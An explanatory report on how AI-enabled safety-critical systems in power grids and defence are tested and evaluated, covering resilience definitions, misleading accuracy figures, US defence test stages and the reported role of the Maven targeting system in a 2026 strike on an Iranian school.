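# Test and evaluation of AI-enabled safety-critical systems in energy and defence

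## What it means to demonstrate resilience

In test and evaluation, engineers measure how a system behaves and use the results to judge whether it is fit for its purpose. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and armed forces have worked this way for decades. Machine-learning models are harder to evaluate because nobody wrote down the rules they follow.

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill people or cut off an essential service. It is AI-enabled if a trained model does part of its work. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how the armed forces test AI-enabled systems in realistic use, applies the label to anything that runs on AI "in whole or in part". The model is usually only one part of a system that also includes sensors, displays, ordinary software and people, and harm comes from a failure of the whole system. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton,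 Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study of AI in US infrastructure, notes that a model failure at a bank may give a customer a needless fraud alert, whereas the failure of an AI-enabled control system at an electric or water utility may cut off power or water.

### A switching tool and a drone

A hypothetical tool is used in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid. A tree touches a transmission line in a storm, and protective equipment disconnects, or "trips", the line within a fraction of a second. The power it carried shifts immediately onto neighbouring lines, in proportions determined by the network's electrical properties. If one of those lines carries more than its rating, it heats up, sags and may trip as well, and a chain of such trips can black out a region. The operator may have only minutes to relieve the overload, for instance by opening or closing circuit breakers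 to reroute the power.

After a trip, the switching tool reads the grid's measurements and recommends switching actions, best first. Its model learned to rank them from thousands of past and simulated trips. The operator decides which action to take, and the model never operates a breaker. If the tool fails, the operator has a fallback, which is a simpler way of working that replaces it. The fallback for this tool is written procedures and a conventional power-flow calculation, which uses known physics to work out how much power each line would carry.

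The defence counterpart is a drone that has to keep navigating when an enemy jams its satellite positioning signal or broadcasts a false one. A model on board compares the camera's view of the ground with a stored map. The fallback is a set of inertial sensors, which estimate position from the drone's own movements, with an error that grows the longer they run alone. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in the war in Ukraine. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to achieve it. Autonomy and AI raise different enough problems that the US Department of Defense issued a separate volume on autonomy, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

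### Reliability, robustness and resilience

People now use "resilience" loosely. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) gathered the views of more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on a definition. Backup teams use the word to mean restoring a system after an AI agent has deleted something, while governance teams use it to mean having proof to show a regulator. Testing needs a more precise definition that also distinguishes resilience from two related ideas.

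Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising, takes this definition from an international standard. The switching tool is reliable if it returns a usable recommendation after every routine line trip for a year.

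Robustness is the ability to keep performing correctly when inputs or conditions vary. The tool is robust if it still ranks actions well when a voltage reading is noisy, or when a heatwave pushes demand into a pattern absent from last year's records. Official definitions differ slightly in strictness. NIST defines a robust system as one that maintains its level of performance in varied circumstances. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it as one that avoids unacceptably poor performance whatever the input. The second definition allows some loss of performance above a minimum acceptable level, and for safety it is usually more useful to know whether a system stays above that level.

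Resilience is the ability to keep an essential function going through a disturbance and to recover afterwards. The function here is the supply of electricity, and the tool is only one means to it. Suppose a data link fails during the storm and the tool stops receiving data from half the network. Even a robust model cannot rank breakers without data on their positions. The control room is resilient if the tool warns that its data are missing, the operator clears the overload using the written procedures, and the tool returns to service once the link is restored. US standards work is moving in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a planned NIST profile for AI in critical infrastructure, including operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The examples in a summary by the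 American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) include systems that degrade gracefully under adverse conditions while alerting their human supervisors.

A very reliable tool may make the control room less resilient if operators rely on it for years and forget how to manage without it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. A year of smooth running is therefore weak evidence of resilience. To assess it, testers have to create a degraded condition, in which something the system relies on is missing, wrong or under attack, and observe how the function is affected.

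### Assertion and demonstration

Most of what a buyer first hears about a system is assertion. A design document that describes a backup data link and an automatic warning records what the engineers intended. A benchmark score helps compare models on a standard set of problems, but the test doesn't involve the buyer's grid or its operators. A vendor may also quote an accuracy figure, such as 97%.

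For an AI-enabled system, the Department of Defense manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct outputs over a specific dataset, so the figure depends on which cases the dataset contains. Suppose the vendor tried the switching tool on 10,000 line trips and its first recommendation cleared the overload in 9,700. Suppose also that a second line was already out of service in 400 of those trips, and that these accounted for 250 of the tool's 300 errors. Then the tool was right 99.5% of the time with one line out and 37.5% of the time with two. The overall figure of 97% is correct, but it doesn't show how often the tool fails when the operator most needs help. NIST therefore asks that accuracy figures always come with clearly defined, realistic test sets and details of the method, and suggests breaking results down by type of data.

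A demonstration is the recorded behaviour of a known test article under stated conditions, judged against criteria set beforehand. If any of these elements is missing, the result can be misleading.

The test article is the exact version and configuration tested. The exact version matters with learned models because training involves chance. The Department of Defense manual warns that several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. A result for the March model does not automatically apply to the one the vendor retrained in June.

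A test result applies only to the stated conditions. If every trial took place in fair weather with all the data links working, the result doesn't cover bad weather or failed links. Approval normally comes with an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system may operate, and the trials must have sampled that range.

Fixing the criteria in advance stops people from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was good enough. In the US Air Force, each programme has a master plan that contains the thresholds and evaluation criteria, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Under the Department of Defense manual, testers also keep an independent dataset that shares no item with the training data and that the developers never see. It has to contain both familiar and new kinds of input, and to allow for erroneous inputs, so that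 a model cannot pass by effectively memorising the answers.

Before testing the switching tool, the test team would write down the software version, the settings and the number of successes needed to pass. It would then run an agreed set of line trips with real operators, cut the data link in some of them, and count how often the operator cleared every overload within ten minutes. The result would be a demonstration even if the tool fell short of the passing count.

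Assertions are weak reasons to rely on a system, but they can still help testers decide whether and how to test it. Testers can use a design document to choose which backup to attack first, and a poor accuracy figure can show that a trial is not worth running.

### From research to approval

Demonstrations come late in a sequence that the US defence budget groups as research, development, test and evaluation. Researchers find out whether a method can work, for example by showing that a model can pick sensible switching actions on a small simulated network. Developers turn the method into a product with live data feeds, a display and alarms. Testers measure what the product does, and evaluators work out what the measurements mean. The last two jobs are easy to confuse. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Department of Defense office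 that oversees developmental testing, describes test as measurements and evaluation as assessments.

If the operators cleared the overload in 46 of 50 trial runs, that figure is the test result. An evaluator examining the four failed runs may find that they all involved one substation, whose layout in the tool's network map was out of date. The evaluation might then be that the tool meets its criterion everywhere else, and that the company must correct the map and repeat those runs.

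After the evaluation, an official who is accountable for the consequences decides whether to use the tool, weighing the evidence against the need. Two utilities could reasonably reach different decisions from the same evaluation if one faces a winter of shortages and the other has spare capacity. The official may also approve the tool with limits, such as barring its use whenever a second line is already out.

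Testing is traditionally either developmental or operational. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check it against its specification. In operational testing, typical users carry out realistic missions or tasks with the system in its intended setting. For the switching tool, a developmental test might replay a thousand recorded trips overnight without operators. An operational test would put an ordinary shift crew at the desks, with alarms sounding and a power station calling, and would reveal problems that the replay cannot, such as a correct recommendation appearing on a screen nobody is watching. According to the National Academies, the Air Force traditionally clears a system for use if it passes operational testing and returns it to developmental testing if it fails.

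The order is less strict with AI because developers retrain models repeatedly. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, testers therefore work alongside developers from the beginning, and the official stages in defence and energy have had to change.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose this claims-based approach to help US defence field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

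### Why a learned model is harder to test

A conventional protective relay might have a single rule, which is to disconnect the line if the current stays above 1,200 amperes for two seconds. A tester reads the rule and tries values on either side of each limit. If the relay acts correctly at 1,250 amperes, the tester has good reason to expect the same at 1,300, because the same line of code handles both. Some older kinds of AI are also sets of rules that people wrote, and the Department of Defense guidebook treats them as "just software".

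The switching tool has no such rule to read. During training, an algorithm adjusted the model's parameters until its outputs matched many examples. Image-recognition models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a single parameter generally has no clear meaning in terms of the task. A tester who opens the file sees only numbers, which don't show where the behaviour changes.

Testers cannot try every input. A small network with 50 breakers has 2<sup>50</sup> combinations of open and closed, about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer checking a million of them each second would need more than 35 years, even without varying the demand, the weather or the faults in the data.

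Nobody tests an aircraft on every possible input. Test pilots fly at chosen heights and speeds, and engineers infer what happens in between, because an aircraft's behaviour generally changes smoothly between nearby points. Engineers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. They cannot make the same inference for learned models, because small changes in input can produce sudden large changes in output, and in most cases, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, no theory predicts where. Bad results may be scattered through the middle of the operating envelope as well as at its edges. Standard statistical test plans assume smooth behaviour between test points, so they tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is.

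The test team has to measure typical and worst-case performance separately. It needs a planned spread of trials to measure typical performance and a deliberate search for failures, with each result guiding the next test, to measure worst-case performance. The team may also be unable to repeat a failure it finds. If a difference in the fourth decimal place of a voltage reading can change the model's recommendation, repeating the same line trip may not reproduce the failure.

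The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. For example, a drone trained to match summer landscapes will eventually fly over snow. For grids, data are scarce on severe disturbances because these are rare. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI built for uncertainty that can be represented statistically struggles with cascading failures and with crises that go beyond its training assumptions. Simulations can supply some of the missing data, but only for the kinds of disaster their developers thought to include.

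Test methods are also less mature for some kinds of learning than for others. The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error, as when a drone learns to fly in a simulator) until test procedures for them mature.

Learned models can still be tested. Mathematical proof can sometimes bound a model's worst error. More often, the rest of the system limits the harm the model's errors can do, which is one reason the same manual has testers concentrate on the model as part of the whole. The switching tool could run each recommendation through the conventional power-flow calculation before showing it, and discard any action that would overload another line. An erratic model would then waste some of the operator's time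 but would seldom endanger the grid. This protection depends on correct measurements, though, because the model and the check use the same ones.

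## Why operators ask for test evidence

AI is already used in both energy and defence, although the figures are patchy. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, lists forecasting weather and demand, controlling vegetation near power lines, and shifting customers' consumption away from busy hours. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI in customer service and inspections. Forecasting is useful because operators must keep supply and demand in balance at every moment. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a better forecast for the next few hours helps them do so in real time, while earlier warning of a spike lets them schedule reserves. These uses affect equipment less directly than the hypothetical switching tool would, because a wrong forecast doesn't open a breaker by itself.

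*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the British technology trade body techUK, puts the number of AI initiatives across the UK Ministry of Defence at more than 400. An initiative can be a small trial or a system in daily use, so the number is a poor guide to how much the ministry depends on AI. The United States has used AI in combat on a large scale, in the Maven targeting system described below.

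Regulators are still finding out how much AI energy companies use. New York's utility regulator did not order companies to list their uses until September 2026. In Britain, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) summarises a techUK paper that asks the government to map where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) commissioned a £348,959 study of the risks of advanced AI in those services, to run from January to July 2026.

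### The buyer bears the consequences

If the switching tool contributes to a blackout, the grid company must answer to its customers and its regulator. But the developer knows more than the company does about why the tool might fail, including which kinds of line trip were missing from the training data and which earlier versions performed badly.

This division is common because, as Buckley reports, most organisations that run critical infrastructure in Britain buy AI instead of building it. The techUK paper therefore treats the purchase as a point of control. Before signing, a grid company can require a trial or access to the developer's test records, but it has much less leverage afterwards. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, describe a similar problem in intelligence and security agencies, which need industry's skills but can lose direct oversight of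 development when they outsource it. Even a government's specialist testers may depend on developers' goodwill. The AI Security Institute examines advanced models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share them.

The developer lacks knowledge too. It may not know that the grid company rebuilt a substation last year, or that only two people work the night shift. Neither side can tell from its own documents how the tool will perform in the company's control room, which is a good reason to run a trial there. Because a trial measures the tool's behaviour, the buyer can also learn a lot without seeing the model's parameters.

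Vendors could reasonably object to repeating every test for every customer. Buckley suggests that reusable evidence would cut costs for both sides. Evidence should be reusable for properties that stay the same between sites, such as whether the software raises an alarm when a reading is missing. Each customer would still have to test the software with its own network data and staff.

### Average accuracy and rare failures

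A buyer choosing between two switching tools might pick the one with the higher accuracy and end up with more blackouts. Suppose tool A is the 97% accurate tool from the earlier example, and another vendor tries tool B on the same 10,000 line trips:

| | Errors in 9,600 trips with one line out | Errors in 400 trips with two lines out | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 50 | 250 | 97% |
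| Tool B | 380 | 20 | 96% |

Suppose also that a wrong recommendation leads to a blackout one time in 1,000 when one line is out, because the operator has time to correct it, and one time in ten when two are out. Over the 10,000 trips, tool A would cause about 25 blackouts (50/1,000 + 250/10). Tool B, although less accurate, would cause about a tenth as many (380/1,000 + 20/10, or about 2.4).

Trips with two lines out are only 4% of the total, so the difference would take a long time to show up in routine service. The company has to create those conditions in a test or ask the vendor for results from them.

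A fair decision takes into account that the existing way of working also fails sometimes. If operators using written procedures choose wrongly in 60 of the 400 difficult trips, tool B would do better than they do and tool A would do worse. An operator who demands perfection from the tool and never measures the procedures could keep the more dangerous option.

### Failures that spread

Companies on a connected grid are affected by each other's mistakes, and they may also share a supplier. Suppose ten neighbouring companies use switching tools that each have a 1% chance of failing in a severe storm. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or one in 100 quintillion. If all ten run the same model and the storm triggers the same flaw in each, the chance could be close to 1%, which makes neighbours far less reliable as backup than they appear.

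Pendleton and colleagues add that utilities and AI depend on each other, since utilities use AI and AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A switching tool that runs in a distant data centre might therefore be unreachable during a blackout it should help to end. The three warned in January 2024 about the concentration of essential computing in a few cloud companies, and they say several large outages have since supported that warning. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, goes further and treats AI infrastructure as a separate critical sector whose links to the other critical sectors need mapping.

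The risk of a failure spreading beyond one company is a strong reason for testing, but a weaker explanation of why an individual operator would ask for it. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and would prevent $5 million of expected losses, of which only $1 million would fall on the company paying for it. The region would benefit overall, but the company would be $1 million worse off. Where failures can spread, regulators may have to require the tests, or companies may have to share the cost.

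### Utilities and the internet

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues mainly argue that utilities are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern repeating with AI, with more at stake. They expect changes to become difficult and prohibitively expensive once AI is embedded in essential services.

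Their remedies apply established practices for managing the risks of new technology to AI in critical infrastructure. They direct these remedies at federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies, and want them in place while heavy investment in AI can still pay for them. In a separate column, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky wants the owners of AI's underlying infrastructure to map, harden and stress-test it, so that the failure of one component doesn't bring down the rest.

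The comparison with the internet is persuasive on cost. A utility that connects a control system first and secures it later has to rebuild something that customers rely on every day. The comparison is weaker on the cause of failure, because an internet connection mainly gave attackers a way in, whereas a model can fail without an attacker. Removing AI may also be harder than disconnecting from the internet, since a company can cut a network link faster than it can replace operators who knew how to run the grid without the tool.

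The loss of those operators is only a forecast, but it affects when to test. While experienced staff remain, testers can compare the control room with and without the tool and record how well the fallback works. Ten years later, the staff relying on the same written procedures may never have used them under pressure, in which case the old result will no longer apply. People who can assess AI are already scarce in some places. A report from Imperial College London lists the lack of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure for assessing AI among the most critical barriers to its wide adoption in UK defence and security.

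Delaying an AI tool for testing also carries risks. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will bring infrastructure operators both new cyber threats and better tools for detecting attacks. If testing delays such a tool for a year, the grid stays exposed for that year, so the operator has to ask for evidence in proportion to the damage the tool could do.

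### Records for regulators and courts

After an accident, a company may have to show that it took reasonable care. A record of the version it tested, the test conditions and the pass criteria is much better evidence than a vendor's brochure. Licences can also require such records before any accident. A British nuclear site licence, for example, requires the operator to justify the plant's safety in writing and control changes to the plant. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by the safety consultancy Adelard, is available on the nuclear regulator's website and sets out how to think about AI in the nuclear setting.

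The New York order requires utilities to file records rather than run tests. On September 17, 2026, the state's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, Utility Dive reported. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will judge against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission is worried about risks including "functional brittleness", the tendency of a system to fail abruptly outside familiar conditions. A utility could meet the filing requirements with thorough policies and still not know how brittle its system is, since only a trial or real use would reveal that.

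Buckley's summary favours a similar use of existing channels in Britain. The techUK paper supports the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but not as the law for governing AI. It recommends leaving AI in essential services to each sector's regulators, adding AI to the incident reports that companies already file, and moving from one-off assessment to continuous monitoring. Incident reports could improve later tests by showing testers which failures occur in practice, but they would come too late to help the people harmed in the first incident.

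### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is a command and intelligence platform that the US company Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on February 28, 2026. That is an average of at least one every 86 seconds. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

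On the first day, missiles also hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran.

The explanation of the strike rests on press reports. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed to a US strike on the school. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Erfan's newsletter, which is openly partisan, and the French trade article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* both relay Bloomberg's account. Their headlines blame AI outright, but the reported findings list it as one of several contributing causes.

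Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

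Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Both could be true of a system that is unsafe to use. If a database still lists a building as a barracks after it has become a school, software that retrieves the entry and adds it to a target list meets its specification and would pass a developmental test. In an operational test, testers could expose the danger by planting out-of-date entries and counting how many the analysts catch at wartime speed. The speed matters because small error rates add up over many targets. A review process that was right about 99.9% of 13,000 targets would still get 13 wrong.

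Little is public about the tests that Maven passed before the war, including which version the testers used and how fast they made the analysts work, so the case isn't evidence that more testing would have saved the school. Some people drew conclusions months before the reported findings of the review became public. In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

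### Is demand really rising?

Operators have good reasons to want test evidence, but those reasons don't prove that they are asking for more of it. Binding rules are the firmest sign of demand, and New York has one. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes twice-yearly reports and calls the move one of the first of its kind in the country. However, the rule applies in only one state, and the demand comes from the regulator rather than the utilities.

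Evidence from purchasing is weaker. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* claims that investors now require evidence about AI in their checks, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that procurement teams are beginning to write AI governance into contracts. techUK's members include companies that sell AI, so a count of contracts that require testing would be more convincing. A contract term on "governance" might also require a policy but no testing. In March 2026, techUK held a workshop for buyers and vendors on separating meaningful evidence from the marketing language that often replaces it, which suggests that some buyers who ask for evidence don't get it.

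Research suggests weak demand in British defence and security for AI assurance, meaning services that measure and report whether a system is trustworthy. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* summarises this research by CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Buyers are confused about what these services offer and short of money for them, and are also held back by slow procurement, barriers to sharing information and organisational culture. Supply is limited too, partly because of skills gaps and unclear rules. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, recognises obstacles across the wider market and considers ways to support it.

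Much of the remaining material consists of calls for action. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws 18 recommendations from four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, which shows concern among people who chose to attend. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) warns that industry is adopting AI faster than it is monitoring the security of its equipment. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company that would gain from more monitoring. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that an executive of Epirus, a maker of counter-drone weapons, told a US Air Force conference that crews need to trust their systems when they have seconds to react. The account includes no test results, and its claim about what crews need comes from a vendor rather than a crew.

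Good survey evidence on operators' demand for test results is hard to find. A useful survey would ask the same operators every year whether they had delayed, limited or rejected an AI-enabled system because its test results were missing or poor. Until someone publishes such figures, a general rise in demand is plausible but unproven. Regulators' interest in AI at utilities has clearly grown. In US defence, however, the Pentagon is trying to remove what its leaders see as testing barriers to fielding AI quickly.

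## How a defence programme is staged

That pressure has so far changed little in the written rules for testing US defence AI. Under those rules, a system goes through five stages: tests of the model alone, tests of the model inside the larger system, tests with users, a full operational test, and monitoring in service. The stages overlap, and a system can return to an earlier stage after a poor result.

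Suppose the army adds a second model to the drone from the earlier example. The new model searches the drone's video for armoured vehicles and draws a box around each one it finds. An operator on the ground checks each box and either reports a vehicle or dismisses the detection. The drone carries no weapon, but artillery may fire at whatever the operator reports. If the model fails, the operator falls back on searching the video unaided.

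### Which rules apply

Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), governs operational and live fire testing across the Department of Defense. Live fire testing measures how well weapons work against targets and how well systems survive attack. Manual 5000.101, issued the same day, adds the procedures for AI. Developmental testing follows Instruction 5000.89 (2020), which the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering lists as its policy.

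The two 2025 guidebooks, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems, give developmental testers non-binding advice. The AI guidebook, from the Department of Defense, also covers the test frameworks of the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. These frameworks divide testing into four areas (the model, its integration, its users and its operational use), which match the first four stages.

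The department has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, but it has kept these texts. In summer 2026, its *DoW Issuances* still listed both instructions and its *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the AI manual, all without amendments. In a July 2026 instruction on testing cyber capabilities, the department tells testers to follow both earlier instructions.

Some related rules changed in 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a new process for setting military requirements in January and a revised instruction on purchasing routes in April. Between those changes, the Department of War issued *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a new manual on cyber testing during development.

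The AI manual is unchanged, so it still excludes generative AI. The general instruction applies to generative systems but has no procedures specific to them. The instruction also mistakenly refers testers of AI-enabled systems to Manual 5000.97, which is not on the department's list of manuals.

### The test master plan

Each programme's manager runs the purchase and, under the Department of Defense instruction, sets up a working group that includes users, developmental and operational testers, intelligence staff, safety officers, and specialists in fields such as AI and statistics. The group writes the test and evaluation master plan, which some programmes call a test strategy. The plan records what the manager and the testers have agreed to test, how, when, at what cost and with what limitations.

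The plan includes a decision key, which links each purchasing decision to the test data it needs. For the drone, buying 20 for a trial unit might need only model tests and a few flights, while buying 2,000 would need the full operational test. The schedule also has to leave time to correct faults and check the corrections before the next phase. Otherwise, if testers find a fault late, the manager has to choose between a delay and a known defect.

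The Department of Defense manual adds several items to the plan for an AI-enabled system, including a description of how testers will build and maintain their datasets, a strategy for evaluating people and machine together, and a plan to monitor for changes that may call for new tests. If the system contains several models, as the drone does, the plan has to cover each one and their combined results.

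The group starts work alongside the purchasing strategy, early enough to influence the contract. Under the manual, testers seek contract terms that give them access to the training data, the trained model and the training settings. If the contract leaves these out, the army may later have to pay extra for them or test the model only through its inputs and outputs.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official who advises the defence secretary, must approve the master plan, the test plan and the resources before operational testing can begin on any programme on a central oversight list. The director's office has lost many of its staff. The list covers the most expensive programmes and others that the director selects, for example because they provide a critical combat capability. A cheap drone might stay off the list, in which case its own military service would supervise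 the testing.

### From a requirement to test flights

The army might at first ask for a system to "help crews find armoured vehicles in all weathers". Nobody can test that request, because it doesn't define "help", the crews' baseline performance or the worst weather in which the system must work. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, testers therefore help write requirements. They check that each requirement is testable in principle and that a test programme for it would be workable.

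For the drone, the working group might settle on these measures:

| What the group measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles that the crew reports correctly within 30 seconds of their coming into view | At least 80% |
| Civilian vehicles that the crew reports as armoured | At most 1% |
| Delay between the camera image and the box on the operator's screen | At most 1 second |
| Armoured vehicles that the model finds in images withheld from the developer | At least 90% |

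The last pass mark is calculated from the first. If operators confirm nine out of ten correct boxes and rarely spot a vehicle the model has missed, the model must find at least 89% of the vehicles (0.80/0.9) for the crew to reach 80%. The group rounds this up to 90%. The manual lists kinds of measure but sets no pass marks, so each programme has to justify its own.

The group then chooses the test conditions. Range, weather, camouflage and light all change how a vehicle looks from the air. With three ranges, three kinds of weather, camouflage nets or none, and day or night, there are 36 combinations (3 × 3 × 2 × 2). The manual mentions combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between conditions systematically. In its cheaper, pairwise form, the team includes every pair of settings at least once, which here takes only nine flights:

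| Range | Clear | Haze | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | No net, day | Net, night | Net, night |
| 2 km | Net, night | Net, day | No net, night |
| 4 km | Net, night | No net, night | Net, day |

If the model fails whenever rain and darkness occur together, the flights at 1 km and 2 km in rain can reveal it. The nine flights could still miss a failure that occurs only when three or four conditions combine. They also leave out the hardest case, a netted vehicle at 4 km in rain at night, so a careful team would add it as a tenth flight.

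Each flight has to cover enough target vehicles to estimate a detection rate, as well as civilian trucks and empty ground. A range filled only with tanks would reveal missed vehicles but few false alarms. The team can't schedule rain, so it may have to wait for it or use a simulator that officials have accredited for the purpose.

### Testing the model alone

The first stage starts with a trained model and four sets of images. The Department of Defense manual gives each set a separate job:

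- Developers train the model on the training set, and nobody may use that set to judge operational performance.
- They adjust the training settings with a validation set.
- Developers and testers share a test set, so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way.
- Operational testers withhold the independent set described earlier, with help from a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager appoints.

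The developer's engineers do most of the early testing, and government testers then check the results. Two basic measures are recall, the share of real vehicles that the model finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that contain a real vehicle. Suppose the withheld set has 2,000 images, of which 400 each show one armoured vehicle. The model draws 380 boxes, 340 of them correct. Its recall is 85% (340/400) and its precision is 89% (340/380). Its accuracy is 95%, since it gets 1,900 of the 2,000 images right, but a model that never drew a box would be 80% accurate.

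Testers also look for weaknesses that a fixed set of images may miss. In fuzz testing, they feed the model random and unexpected inputs, such as frames with missing strips. In differential testing, they run similar models on the same images and examine the images on which the models disagree. People need to label only those images, which makes differential testing useful for combat video.

This stage produces two documents, a data card and a model card. The data card describes where the images came from and how people labelled them. The model card gives the model's measured performance under various conditions, its intended uses and its limits. The drone's model card should show, for example, whether the training images included snow.

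The model's recall of 85% is below the required 90%, so the developers go back to training. Suppose the second version finds 368 of the 400 vehicles, with the same 40 false boxes. Its recall is now 92%, so it can move on. But if the developers repeat this cycle many times against the same withheld images, they can fit the model to the test even though they never see the images. Under the manual, the independent set grows over time, which reduces the problem if the new images differ enough from the old ones.

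### Putting the model into the drone

The second stage tests the model with the drone's camera, computer, radio link and display. The contractor and government developmental testers run it. According to the National Academies, developmental testing in the US Air Force centres on safety of flight. It also covers hardware and software integration and compliance with the contract.

A model that ran on a large laboratory computer may be too big for the drone's computer. Engineers therefore compress it, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers consider how this affects performance. Suppose recall falls from 92% to 88%. The earlier pass no longer counts, because the compressed model is a different test article. The team might retrain the model in its compressed form or install a more powerful computer, which would use more of the battery.

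Before anyone flies the drone, testers can connect its real computer to simulated video. This hardware-in-the-loop test shows whether the box appears within a second and what happens when frames arrive late. The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. Engineers probably could not prove that the model recognises every tank, but they might well prove that the display software never sends a report until the operator has confirmed it.

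The drone's two models can also produce a failure in combination. Suppose the recognition model correctly identifies a tank, but the navigation model's estimate of the drone's position is off by 200 metres. The operator confirms the tank and sends artillery the location of a farmhouse. Each model might have passed its own test, since a 200-metre error may be harmless when the drone only has to find its way home. Testers would catch this by measuring the error in the target's reported location.

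This stage produces test reports and a list of deficiencies. The programme manager tracks the list and holds regular review boards. A serious deficiency should keep the drone out of the next phase until engineers have corrected it and testers have checked the correction.

### Testing with crews

Developmental testers traditionally work with engineers and test pilots, and in many programmes ordinary users first try the system late. To involve users earlier, the Department of Defense (2023) calls for actual operators to run complete scenarios in a controlled setting before operational testing begins, in a published extract from Instruction 5000.89. For the drone, soldiers might sit at the real control station, find vehicles in recorded and live video, and send practice reports to an artillery post.

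Under the AI manual, the measures at this stage include workload, response time, and how well users can predict and interpret what the system does. Testers also assess whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

Vehicles are much rarer in the field than in the withheld images, and this affects how users behave. Suppose one image in 100 shows an armoured vehicle. In 10,000 images, the model finds 92 of the 100 vehicles. It also draws about 248 false boxes, assuming it draws them on 2.5% of the other 9,900 images, the same rate as in the laboratory. Only about a quarter of the boxes then contain a vehicle, compared with 90% in the laboratory.

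After an hour in which most boxes are false, operators may start dismissing boxes too quickly. If they confirm 80% of the correct boxes instead of 90%, the crew's success rate falls from 83% (0.92 × 0.9) to 74% (0.92 × 0.8), below the pass mark, even though the model hasn't changed. The team could raise the model's confidence threshold for drawing a box, though it would then miss more vehicles, or have a second soldier check the dismissed boxes. According to the guidebook, such findings can shape how the army will use the system as well as how engineers build it.

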